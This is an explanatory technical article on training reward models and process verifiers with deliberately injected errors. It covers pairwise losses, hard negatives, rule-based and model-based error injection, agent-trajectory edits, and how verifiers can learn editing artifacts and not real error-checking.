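# Training reward models and verifiers on deliberately injected errors

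## What are injected errors, and why train on them?

An injected error is a mistake deliberately added to a correct answer by a person, a language model or a simple rule. The edit is usually small, such as a wrong date in a biography, a minus sign where a plus belongs, or a proof step that no longer follows from the one before. Researchers use the edited answers to train verifiers, which are models that judge whether an answer, or a single step of it, is correct. The goal is for verifiers to catch natural errors, the mistakes that language models make while trying to answer correctly. Researchers train on injected errors because natural errors are hard to collect with reliable labels, while injected errors are easy to make and their locations are known.

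Suppose a customer buys four pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. A correct solution has two steps. The pens cost 12 dollars, so the change is 8 dollars. If someone changes the 12 to a 14, the solution contains an injected error. The original and edited solutions can then serve as a better and a worse answer to the same question.

### Reward models and preference pairs

A language model can give many answers to one question, and a reward model ranks them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design: a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a question and answer into a single score. Developers train it to give better answers higher scores. They then use the scores in best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, or in reinforcement learning, which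 makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The training data are preference pairs. Each pair holds two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). The standard way to learn from them goes back to the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives every item a hidden positive strength and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, gives

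$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

for a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

This loss has become the default for reward models that learn from pairs, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026).

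If the two answers get equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 4 points, the loss drops to about 0.02; if it trails by 2, the loss is about 2.1. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and the model's scores rank answers without showing whether any of them is correct. The loss also doesn't include the reason the chosen answer is better, so the model has to infer it from whatever differences the pairs happen to contain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and notes that the choice of prompts and answers determines which distinctions the model can learn.

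### Scoring steps and writing critiques

One number for a long solution gives no hint of where the solution went wrong. A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step. Its training data carry a label $y_i$ for every step, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect (some datasets add a neutral label), and the model outputs a probability $r_i$ that step $i$ is correct, given the question and the steps before it. The usual loss is

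$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\Big].$$

A wrong step adds 2.3 to the loss if the model rates it at 0.9, but only 0.1 if the model rates it at 0.1. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a PRM can also learn from pairs of steps, with the same pairwise loss as above. Many systems rank whole solutions by their lowest step score.

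Steps that come after a mistake are hard to label. The change of 6 dollars follows correctly from the false premise that the pens cost 14 dollars, so it is unclear whether the subtraction is a good step. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, consider the correctness of such later steps ill-defined. They instead label the solution up to a given point as sound or unsound, and it stays unsound once an error has occurred. The step that matters under this convention is the first-error step, the earliest one that does not follow from what came before, which here is the multiplication.

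A critic is a verifier that describes in words what is wrong with an answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built one at OpenAI for code. It reads a question and an answer and writes comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the answer. Critics are hard to judge because a person has to decide whether each complaint is true and whether the critic missed something worse. If someone planted a bug in the code beforehand, it is easy to check at least whether the critique mentions that bug.

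### Why the rejected answer should be hard

In machine learning, a negative is a counterexample, and a hard negative is one that is difficult to tell from the real thing. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for data points that are difficult to distinguish from a reference point, in a method that trains a model to pull similar items together and push others apart. For verifiers, a hard negative is a rejected answer so close to a correct one that telling them apart takes careful checking.

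Other negatives are of little use, partly because the pairwise loss hardly changes the model on pairs it already separates well. The loss has slope $-\sigma(-\Delta)$ with respect to the score gap $\Delta$. The slope has size 0.5 for a pair the model cannot yet separate, but only about 0.02 once the chosen answer leads by 4 points. When a careful solution is paired with a random wrong answer, such as a reply to another question, the model reaches that gap almost at once. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) dismisses random negatives from other problems as often too easy for this reason. A random wrong answer also differs from the chosen one in length, tone, layout and topic, and the model can use any of these to push the scores apart while ignoring the arithmetic.

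Plausible wrong answers are also the ones that do damage in use. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for best-of-n with a verifier that only says yes or no. Let $p$ be the share of correct answers among the samples and $\alpha$ the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If it never rejects a correct answer, then as n grows the chance of ending up with a correct one approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

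If half the samples are correct and the verifier accepts half of the wrong ones ($\alpha = 0.5$), the selected answer is correct at most 67% of the time, however many samples are drawn. Cutting $\alpha$ to 0.1 raises that limit to 91%. Wrongly rejecting correct answers has a milder effect, since drawing more samples makes up for it. Real reward models give graded scores, so the limit is less exact in practice, but the asymmetry is a good reason to care most about wrong answers that look right.

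Harder examples are not always better, though. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that in direct preference optimisation, which tunes a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, pairs with a large quality gap gave better results than close ones. *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (2020) reports that the easiest 95% or so of negatives were unnecessary, but the very hardest did harm because too many of them belonged to the same class as the item they were supposed to contrast with. Unreliable labels probably also explain part of the trouble with close preference pairs, where the label can rest on a slight difference in somebody's opinion. Injecting an error avoids this problem because the two answers are nearly identical, yet there is no doubt about which is worse.

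*HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a rejected response as hard when its reward score is close to that of the preferred response. Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar scores. For example, "4 × 3 = 14" differs from the correct equation by one digit, but any competent verifier will detect the error immediately.

### Where negatives come from

The most direct way to get labelled errors is to have people find them. PRM800K, the best-known dataset of this kind, contains about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of mathematical solutions. A great strength of the dataset is that its errors are natural, since a language model wrote the solutions and people marked what was wrong. But checking is slow, skilled work. In a study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience took around fifty minutes to write a critique of one piece of code.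 Much of the labour also goes into confirming good steps, since Agrawal and colleagues found that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct.

Repeated sampling can label steps without human annotators. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) took a solution to a problem with a known answer, cut it off after a given step and had a language model finish it eight times. If at least one of the eight endings reached the right answer, they labelled the step good. A softer version of the label is the fraction of endings that succeed. The method produced hundreds of thousands of labelled solutions, but it needs a known final answer, and a ten-step solution can require some eighty continuations. More important, the label measures whether the model can still reach the right answer from that point, not whether the step is correct. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware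 Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) trace much of the noise in such labels to this mismatch.

Injection adds a mistake to a correct answer instead of searching a wrong answer for one, so the label is known when the example is made. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) describes the best case: a correct chain of steps, a corrupted chain identical to it up to step $k$, and a record of both $k$ and the type of error at that step. Human labels can also supply the position, but they are expensive. Sampling gives only an indirect estimate of the position and no control over the type.

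Having two nearly identical solutions is as useful as having the label. *StructReward* (2026), which presents a training method for models that reason over images and text, points out that natural wrong solutions may contain several interacting errors. Rewriting exactly one step of a correct solution makes it much clearer what the model should learn from the comparison. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, call injected pairs "more controllable" than randomly sampled ones, since developers who know that a model tends to drop terms from a calculation can create examples of that error. Injection also helps train critics because it guarantees that there is an error to find. Many answers from a good model contain no serious mistake, so critiques of them provide little to learn from.

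The label is certain only if the original answer was sound and the edit introduced an error. Changing "12" to "a dozen", for example, does not. Injection also doesn't always save human labour. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs by hand because they wanted subtle ones. This gave them known reference bugs but did not lower their labour costs.

Training on injected errors is older than today's reward models. Earlier researchers faced the same shortage of labelled mistakes, and by the end of the 2010s they were already using sentences with swapped names and numbers to train classifiers that check the factual accuracy of summaries, and programs with swapped variables or operators to train bug detectors. As reward models spread, the method moved to mathematics and general question answering, where the corrupted text became the rejected half of a preference pair or the incorrect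 step in a PRM's training data.

### Finding errors or recognising edits

In the pens example, an editor who changes only the first step produces a solution in which the pens cost 14 dollars and the change is still 8 dollars. A language model that really miscalculated would more likely carry its mistake forward and arrive at 6. The edited solution therefore contains two clues, the false multiplication and a number that the next step doesn't use. The second clue almost never appears in the original solutions. It is an injection signature, meaning any regularity that marks an answer as edited and is not itself the error. An unlikely word in the middle of a fluent sentence can also be one.

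A verifier can separate these pairs by checking the multiplication or by looking for the break between the steps, and both methods reduce the training loss equally. A test set built by the same editor contains the same breaks, so it will not show which method the verifier learned. A verifier that only looks for breaks will score well on that test set and then accept "14 dollars, so 6 dollars" when a language model writes it. Agrawal and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid synthetic edits altogether, because the edits can leave superficial artifacts that a model may exploit.

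Even if the editing were seamless, injected errors would still differ from the ones models make. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs do not come from the natural distribution of model errors, and Chi and Wang acknowledge that their error templates may not cover the range of mistakes in open-ended reasoning. A verifier might learn to catch the mistakes that editors think of but get no practice with the ones that models make. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the examples a model is trained on and those it is used on. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, see it as a general weakness of PRMs that learn from a fixed set of errors. So a verifier trained on injected errors can fail on natural ones because it learned to recognise editing or because it learned to find the wrong sort of error, and the two failures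 call for different remedies.

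## How is an error put into a correct answer?

Which of these two failures a verifier is exposed to depends largely on how the error gets into the answer. Researchers inject errors by applying fixed rules, by prompting language models to edit a correct text, and by instructing models to answer badly from the start. For agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as search engines), they alter the record of what the agent did.

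A small problem can illustrate most of these methods. A school has four boxes of 12 pens and gives away 15 pens. How many are left? A correct solution has two steps, 4 × 12 = 48 and then 48 − 15 = 33.

### Editing by rule

The simplest way to inject an error is with a short program. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) built a classifier that checks whether a summary agrees with its source news article. To make training data, they took single sentences from articles to serve as one-line summaries and used rules to introduce errors into them.

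| Rule | Original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux |
| Number swap | a lien of 12.6 million dollars | a lien of 3.45 million dollars |
| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |

The program replaces names only with names and numbers only with numbers, both from the same article, so the result stays roughly on topic. It also records where it made the change. Kryściński and colleagues chose these rules after finding that wrong names, numbers and pronouns were the most common factual errors in the real summaries they studied.

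Rules like these don't take meaning into account. Bordeaux is a city, so a reader can tell it isn't a football coach without opening the article. The false lien is a much better training example because a reader can't detect the error from the sentence alone.

Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, used an even cruder rule for arithmetic. They replaced every digit in a solution step with a random one and left all other characters alone, so that "4 × 12 = 48" might become "7 × 30 = 91". Their program redraws the digits until the step differs from the original, and it skips steps without digits. They used the pairs of original and corrupted steps to tune the answering model through direct preference optimisation (DPO), and trained no reward model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the accuracy of the model Falcon2-11B rose from 54.7% to 58.9%, or to 59.3% with three corrupted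 versions of each step. On ARC, a set of science questions, its accuracy didn't change.

Lahlou and colleagues also tried rejected steps written by weaker models. These did less well, at 56.1% with Llama-7B and 53.7% with Gemma-2B, and the Gemma-2B result was below that of the untuned model. Because weak models often get the step right, the researchers scrambled the digits in these steps too. The results are therefore a poor comparison of injected and natural errors.

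Other programs make smaller changes. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) describes one that shifts integers by one, doubles them or halves them until exactly half the statements in a solution are false. For common-sense questions, it negates each statement with probability one half. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a study of whether models follow corrupted reasoning, swaps operators, raises numbers by one and turns "plus" into "minus" while keeping the length and syntax of the step. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) rates a step by how far it raises the probability of the right answer relative to four wrong ones. It samples the wrong answers from a model, and swaps operators or inverts signs only when the model keeps getting an easy problem right.

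### Prompting a model to edit

A program can only alter what it can locate, such as a digit or a name. A language model can also put an error into an inference, a definition or a causal claim, and then reword the sentence so that it reads naturally. The prompt may be very short. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) gives a model the role of "factual corruption generator" and has it rewrite a correct answer with two or three factual errors, in fluent and confident prose. For mathematics, *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model that wrote a correct solution to place a plausible miscalculation, a logical inversion or a flipped sign in the middle of it.

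Xu and colleagues introduced the best-documented method of this kind, RISE (error-injected self-editing), in 2024. It uses injected errors to train the model that answers the questions, not a reward model or verifier, so its results are only indirect evidence about verifiers.

Xu and colleagues had a model solve each of about 9,000 maths problems five times. When a problem had both right and wrong final answers, they kept one solution of each kind as a pair of natural answers. The same model then edited the correct solution one step at a time to introduce errors. Each prompt contained the problem, the earlier steps, the current step and one of five instructions, chosen at random. Four of the five instructions end by telling the model not to mention the error. Xu and colleagues had the model edit its own solutions because they expected it to pick out the tokens (word fragments) that are easy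 to get wrong.

The five error types came from solutions that the researchers' models had produced. GPT-4o later sorted the errors that one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, made on MATH, a set of competition problems. About 29% of these errors fitted none of the five types.

| Error type | Edit | On the pens problem | Share of Llama-3.1-8B's errors on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | REPLACE a number | 4 × 12 = 46 | 33.5% |
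| Substitution | REPLACE a value or symbol | 4 × 15 = 60 | 28.0% |
| Omission | DELETE a term | 48 pens are left | 6.5% |
| Order | SWAP two terms | 15 − 48 = 33 | 1.4% |
| Operator | REPLACE a calculation symbol | 48 + 15 = 33 | 1.5% |

An edit changes only about ten tokens. To exclude heavier rewriting, Xu and colleagues keep a pair only if the Levenshtein distance between the two versions is below a threshold. This distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the other. The main experiments use a threshold of 0.05, so the distance is presumably a share of the text's length. In that case, at most two of the 44 characters in the step "Four boxes of 12 pens hold 4 × 12 = 48 pens." could change. Accuracy on MATH varied little with the threshold, staying between 59.3% and 59.9% for values from 0.01 to 0.2.

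Training combines both sorts of pair. DPO scores a text by how much more likely training has made it. If $\pi_M$ is the original model, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $c$ the problem with any earlier steps, the score is

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid c)}{\pi_M(y \mid c)},$$

and the loss for a correct text $y^+$ and a wrong one $y^-$ is $-\log\sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big)$. This is the pairwise loss of a reward model, with the change in likelihood standing in for the reward. RISE adds up three terms:

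$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RISE}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{steps}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{solutions}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}}.$$

The first loss term compares an edited step with the original step, given the correct steps before it. The second compares whole solutions. The third is the negative log-likelihood of the correct text, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.05, and it applies only when the correct text has become less likely than it was under the original model.

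The third term is needed because the two texts in each pair are nearly identical. The model can widen the gap between their scores by making both texts less likely, as long as the wrong one's probability falls faster. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.4, the correct step has become about a third as likely as before ($s = -0.4$), and the wrong step's probability has fallen much further ($s = -2.4$). The gap is then 2 and the DPO loss is only 0.13, although the model has become less likely to write the correct step.

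Qwen2-7B, a small open model, improved by 3.0 points in accuracy on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues report a gain of 7.9 points on MATH, but the accuracies in their table differ by 7.7. They also trained the model with parts of the method removed.

| Training of Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 52.2% |
| Natural pairs only (ordinary DPO) | 88.3% | 58.2% |
| Edited pairs only | 88.0% | 58.1% |
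| Both, without the likelihood term | 88.2% | 59.4% |
| Both, with the likelihood term (RISE) | 88.4% | 59.9% |

Most of the headline gain therefore comes from ordinary DPO. Adding edited pairs raises the MATH score by 1.7 points, or 85 of its 5,000 test problems. More interestingly, edited pairs alone did as well as natural ones (third row). On the newer Qwen2.5-7B, the advantage over ordinary DPO almost disappeared, at 75.06% against 75.00%. Models of 70 to 72 billion parameters gained less from the whole procedure, between 0.3 and 1.4 points on these two test sets.

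The choice of error types mattered little. When Xu and colleagues replaced the five instructions with a single request to introduce some error, accuracy on MATH fell from 59.9% to 59.7%. Making one type dominate the mixture lowered accuracy by about a point. Using more edited pairs per problem lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-7B, but Llama-3.1-8B, which produces longer solutions, did best with three pairs per problem.

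GPT-4o also labeled the first error in each wrong solution, after labeling 46 of 50 hand-checked cases correctly. RISE reduced substitution errors and omitted terms, but ordinary DPO did not. Errors outside the five types, mainly misunderstandings of the problem or of a concept, became more frequent after both kinds of training, though the increase was slightly smaller with RISE.

*SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) extended self-editing beyond mathematics. The model rewrites whole answers to general questions, adding a logical, factual or computational error, or a fabrication. It is then trained with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad and needs no matched pairs. Here too, the training tunes the answering model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average over seven test scores rose from 64.3 to 70.2, compared with 65.7 when training used the same dataset's ordinary rejected answers.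 Much of the rise came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. With Llama3-8B, truthfulness improved sharply, but accuracy on MATH and GSM8K fell by two to three points.

Naming the error types helped more here than in RISE. Asking for errors without specifying a type gave an average of 68.5, 1.7 points below the mixture of all three types. The size of the editing model also mattered. Edits from a version with 1.5 billion parameters gave an average of 66.4, while edits from one with 72 billion gave 71.0, slightly above the 70.2 that the model achieved with its own edits.

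### Instructing a model to answer badly

A model can also write a wrong answer from scratch when a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's question) tells it to include subtle mistakes. Part of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, was made this way. Such an answer shows no signs of editing, but it differs from the correct answer in many places, so the error has no recorded position and the comparison between the two answers is less exact.

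In *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), the model writes its own harmful instruction. It first attempts the problem, then uses that attempt to write an instruction meant to induce flawed reasoning on the same problem. The method needs no reference answer, so nothing in the procedure confirms that the reasoning goes wrong.

*Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) makes errors begin at a chosen step of a solution without instructing the model to make a mistake. It raises the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. If the temperature jumps and stays high, the model starts producing garbled strings, which contain no reasoning mistake to learn from.

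Agrawal and colleagues make a wrong step by taking a later step from the same solution and offering it as the next one. For the pens problem, "48 − 15 = 33" would appear as the first line. The step is true and relevant, but it comes too early. Because its wording is unchanged, it has no traces of editing. It is less clear whether it counts as an error, because a solver who multiplied in their head could reasonably start there.

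### Editing an agent's plan or tool use

An agent's trajectory consists of the user's messages, the agent's own messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Mistakes can occur in the plan, in a tool call or in the agent's account of a result. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built Plan-RewardBench, which has 1,171 pairs of trajectories for testing whether reward models and other judges prefer the better one. They also suggest building training data the same way. About 70% of the trajectories are natural runs by various models on the same tasks, 22% come from edits by a language model, and 8% come from rule-based edits.

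The rules differ by situation:

- In planning tasks, the program drops or swaps a constraint such as a budget or a deadline, breaks the dependency between two steps, corrupts a sum, or replaces an entity with a similar one.
- Where no available tool can help, it inserts a pointless call, or a claim about a result that no tool returned.
- After a tool has failed, it makes the agent repeat the same failing call, misdiagnose the problem or give up too soon.
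- For harmful requests, it makes the agent comply, refuse too late, or refuse only on the ground that it lacks the means.

The model-written edits start from the best trajectories and are more tightly constrained. The editor must leave every tool call and tool response unchanged, edit only text that the user sees, introduce one kind of failure and keep the style. Suppose a user asks for a train on Friday and then switches to Saturday. A minimal edit would keep all the searches and change only the closing message, so that it recommends the Friday train. Wang and colleagues discard an edit if it unintentionally contradicts the tool outputs, changes the user's request, or leaves a difference in length or format that would make the pair trivial to tell apart.

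Language models check whether the edit made each trajectory worse. They score each trajectory three times from 1 to 5, and the median counts. Strong disagreements get a further review. A separate judge then compares the two trajectories in each pair, and only pairs whose ranking it confirms are kept. None of the models that wrote or edited trajectories act as judges. Human annotators compared 291 pairs, and their agreement with one another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals.

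### One problem, three wrong solutions

The pens problem shows how much depends on what happens after the edit.

| Version | First step | Second step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 × 12 = 48 | 48 − 15 = 33 | 33 |
| 48 changed to 46, next step untouched | 4 × 12 = 46 | 48 − 15 = 33 | 33 |
| 48 changed to 46, next step recomputed | 4 × 12 = 46 | 46 − 15 = 31 | 31 |
| Problem misread | 4 × 12 = 48 | 48 + 15 = 63 | 63 |

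The untouched version has the telltale break between steps described earlier, because the 46 turns back into 48. Its final answer is also still right, so a program that labels solutions by their final answers would label it correct.

Recomputing the second step removes the contradiction, so the only way to find the error is to check that 4 × 12 is 48. A program can recompute the steps if they exist in symbolic form. Otherwise a language model has to rewrite the rest of the solution, and it may change other things too. RISE avoids this problem by comparing single steps, so there is no later step for the edited one to contradict.

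The misreading is a natural mistake in which the solver takes "gives 15 away" to mean that the school is given 15 more pens. Both calculations are correct, so a verifier that only checks arithmetic will accept them. To catch the error, it has to compare the solution with the question. An injector could reach the same numbers by flipping the minus sign and recomputing, but its text would probably read "the school gives away 15 pens, so 48 + 15 = 63", where the words still describe subtraction and contradict the addition. A solver who had really misread the problem would write that the school receives 15 pens, which fits the addition.

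### What an injector has to check

Methods that inject errors often assume that the original answer was right and that the edit made it wrong. Xu and colleagues accept every step of a solution whose final answer is correct, and they reason that almost any change to a number or symbol in a calculation will make it wrong. That is mostly true, but a SWAP that turns 4 × 12 into 12 × 4 leaves the calculation correct. Similarly, PORT checks that a step has changed, but not that it is wrong. An entity swap can also introduce no error if the article refers to one person by two names.

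Comparing final answers catches the recomputed pens solution but misses the untouched one. A second model can judge the edit instead, but it can also make mistakes. Rao and colleagues had large models check their edited answers for the intended type of error. Depending on the type and the judge, the models found it in about 39,000 to 47,000 answers. The dataset has some 64,000 prompts, so if each prompt yielded one edit per type, the judges did not find the intended error in a quarter or more of the edits. They still found it several times as often as in the dataset's original rejected answers.

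The supposedly correct answers need checking too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 suspicious factual items from RewardBench 2 and judged about half of them to be mislabeled, because the answer marked correct was vague, fabricated or in the wrong format. In one item, which compared handheld computers from 1985 and 1988, the chosen answer contained invented specifications. The audit had already selected these items as suspicious, so the error rate of one half does not apply to the whole set. Discarding doubtful examples takes less work than auditing them. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which trains models to extract information from pairs of texts, drops an example when it cannot produce a valid wrong answer.

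An error must also stay plausible. Rao and colleagues prompted for errors of four severities and trained a model on each. The average score was 66.4 after minor errors, 67.4 after moderate ones and 68.5 after major ones, but only 64.4 when the answers were almost entirely wrong, about the same as the untrained model's 64.3. Errors can therefore be too subtle as well as too obvious, at least for tuning an answering model. Accuracy on GSM8K, however, fell below the untrained model's at every severity. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, argue that breaking the logical structure of a solution is not enough, because reward models easily detect such breaks. They want each step to look reasonable on its own while the whole leads to a wrong conclusion. Rules have particular trouble producing plausible errors. For example, halving the 15 in the pens problem makes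 the school give away seven and a half pens.

Finally, nothing except the error should change. The most common unintended difference is length. Rao and colleagues found that fabricated answers tended to be noticeably shorter. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* favours replacing one extracted item with another over adding or removing items, so that length is a poor clue to which answer is better. In Plan-RewardBench, chosen and rejected trajectories have nearly the same average length in most categories, but for safety refusals the rejected ones average 2,233 tokens and the chosen ones 1,219, so a judge could do well there just by preferring the shorter trajectory. Style has to be checked by people. Shihab and colleagues reviewed 200 corrupted solutions by hand and found that 98% had kept the tone and formatting of the original.

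Even when the correct and incorrect texts match perfectly in length and style, only the incorrect one has been edited. Kryściński and colleagues reduced this difference by altering correct sentences too. They translated some into another language and back, which rewords a sentence without changing its meaning, and kept the label "correct". They also duplicated or deleted random words in training examples of both classes. RISE, PORT and SeaPO instead take their correct texts unedited from a model or a dataset, so every edited text in their training data is wrong.

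## What can a model learn from a pair that differs by one edit?

The pairwise loss rewards a model for using any difference that separates chosen answers from rejected ones, so what the model learns depends on how the answers were written. When one answer is an edited copy of the other, they differ only in what the edit changed, without the many other differences that separately written answers can have.

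### Two answers written separately

Suppose that the chosen answers to a prompt come from a distribution $p_+$ and the rejected ones from a distribution $p_-$, with each pair combining one independent draw from each. For example, $p_+$ could describe the solutions of a strong model and $p_-$ those of a weak one. Take two particular texts, $a$ and $b$. A pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected turns up with probability $p_+(a)\,p_-(b)$, and the reverse pair with probability $p_+(b)\,p_-(a)$. Writing $\Delta = r(a) - r(b)$ for the gap between their scores, the two cases add this much to the expected loss:

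$$-p_+(a)\,p_-(b)\log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; p_+(b)\,p_-(a)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives

$$e^{\Delta} = \frac{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)}{p_+(b)\,p_-(a)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = \log\frac{p_+(a)}{p_-(a)} - \log\frac{p_+(b)}{p_-(b)}.$$

This has to hold for every two texts, and one score satisfies all the conditions at once, up to a constant:

$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}.$$

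The best reward for a text is the logarithm of the ratio of its density among chosen answers to its density among rejected ones. Correctness is not part of this formula, so a text that makes up 6% of the chosen answers and 2% of the rejected ones scores $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ whether or not its arithmetic is right. *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) gives the classical version of this result, that the most accurate rules for telling two sources apart rank texts by this ratio.

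A classifier that can tell two models' answers apart won't necessarily rank one model's answers well. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained classifiers to separate GPT-5.1's answers from those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, using eight features such as length and rated helpfulness. The classifiers ranked a random GPT-5.1 answer above a random GPT-OSS answer 83% of the time for answers written for adults and 91% for answers written for children. The researchers then used the scores to pick the best of 16 GPT-OSS answers, but the pick beat a random alternative in only 58.2% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. They suspect that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much, but the task had also changed, from telling two models apart to comparing answers from one model.

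Human labels give the score a different meaning because they depend on the judgement of the person comparing the answers. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) shows that if people choose options in proportion to how strongly they prefer them, the best reward is the logarithm of the annotator's preference for each text, up to a constant. With injected errors, the original is always chosen and the edited copy always rejected without anyone comparing them, so the label records where a text came from.

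### An answer and its edited copy

When the rejected answer is an edit of the chosen one, the two draws are no longer independent. Let $q(b \mid a)$ be the probability that the injector turns $a$ into $b$. The pair with $a$ chosen now has probability $p_+(a)\,q(b \mid a)$, and the reverse pair has probability $p_+(b)\,q(a \mid b)$. By the same calculation, the best gap for this pair is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_+(a)\,q(b \mid a)}{p_+(b)\,q(a \mid b)}.$$

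*Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* (Ceylan and Gutmann, 2018) uses pairs of this type to estimate how probable different data are, by training a model to tell real examples from slightly altered copies. In the paper's main case, an altered copy could itself have been a real example, and the model's score ends up measuring the probability of the data. If the copy could never have been real, the best gap between the two scores becomes arbitrarily large.

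Injected errors belong to that second case. The original answer is correct and the edited copy is wrong, so $p_+(b) = 0$ and the reverse pair never occurs. The loss reduces to $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which keeps shrinking as the gap grows. Any score that ranks every original above its own edit can bring this loss arbitrarily close to zero when multiplied by a large enough constant, so every such score is optimal, whatever it is based on.

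When each training pair contains a solution and its own edited copy, no pair compares one solution with another's edit. Suppose two correct solutions to the same problem, $a_1$ and $a_2$, have incorrect edited copies $b_1$ and $b_2$. A reward model that scores $a_1$ at 5, $b_1$ at 4, $a_2$ at 2 and $b_2$ at 1 ranks both pairs correctly but puts the wrong solution $b_1$ above the correct $a_2$. Best-of-n selection makes this kind of comparison when it chooses between different solutions. Training on independently drawn answers would penalise this ranking, because some pairs would compare $a_2$ with $b_1$.

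The loss also has no term for a wrong answer that the injector never produces. A reward model could give "the pens cost 14 dollars, so the change is 6 dollars" the highest score of all without raising its training loss. In practice, models extend what they learned from the training pairs to similar texts, but the pairs don't determine which texts count as similar. That depends on the features the model happened to pick up.

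Still, using an edited copy rules out many differences the model could otherwise learn from. If the score is a weighted sum of features, only the difference between the two texts' features affects the loss, so the topic, tone, layout and most of the wording, which both texts share, cancel out. Ceylan and Gutmann also found that close negatives help. On data lying close to a thin ring, their error in estimating a parameter was about a tenth as large with altered copies of the data as with unrelated noise. Most of the noise fell inside the ring and was too easy to recognise.

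### Signature against checking: a worked case

As a made-up example, suppose an injection signature, such as an unlikely word, appears in 95% of injected negatives and never in correct answers or natural errors. Suppose also that real checking finds the error in 70% of pairs, whether injected or natural. A verifier that finds no reason to prefer either answer gives them equal scores, and the tie counts as half right. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012), a theoretical study of ranking, uses the same convention, breaking ties at random.

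A verifier that only reads the signature ranks 97.5% of injected pairs correctly, because it gets the 95% that have a signature and guesses right on half of the rest. On natural pairs it finds no signature and gets 50%. A verifier that only checks for errors gets 85% on both kinds of pair, because checking settles 70% of them and it guesses right on half of the rest. A tied pair has a loss of 0.69, and a pair that the verifier separates by a wide gap has a loss near zero, so the lowest loss each verifier can reach is about 0.69 times the fraction of pairs it ties. The last row assumes that checking succeeds equally often with and without a signature.

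| Verifier | Injected pairs | Natural pairs | Lowest training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the signature | 97.5% | 50% | 0.035 |
| Checks the answer | 85% | 85% | 0.208 |
| Does both | 99.25% | 85% | 0.010 |

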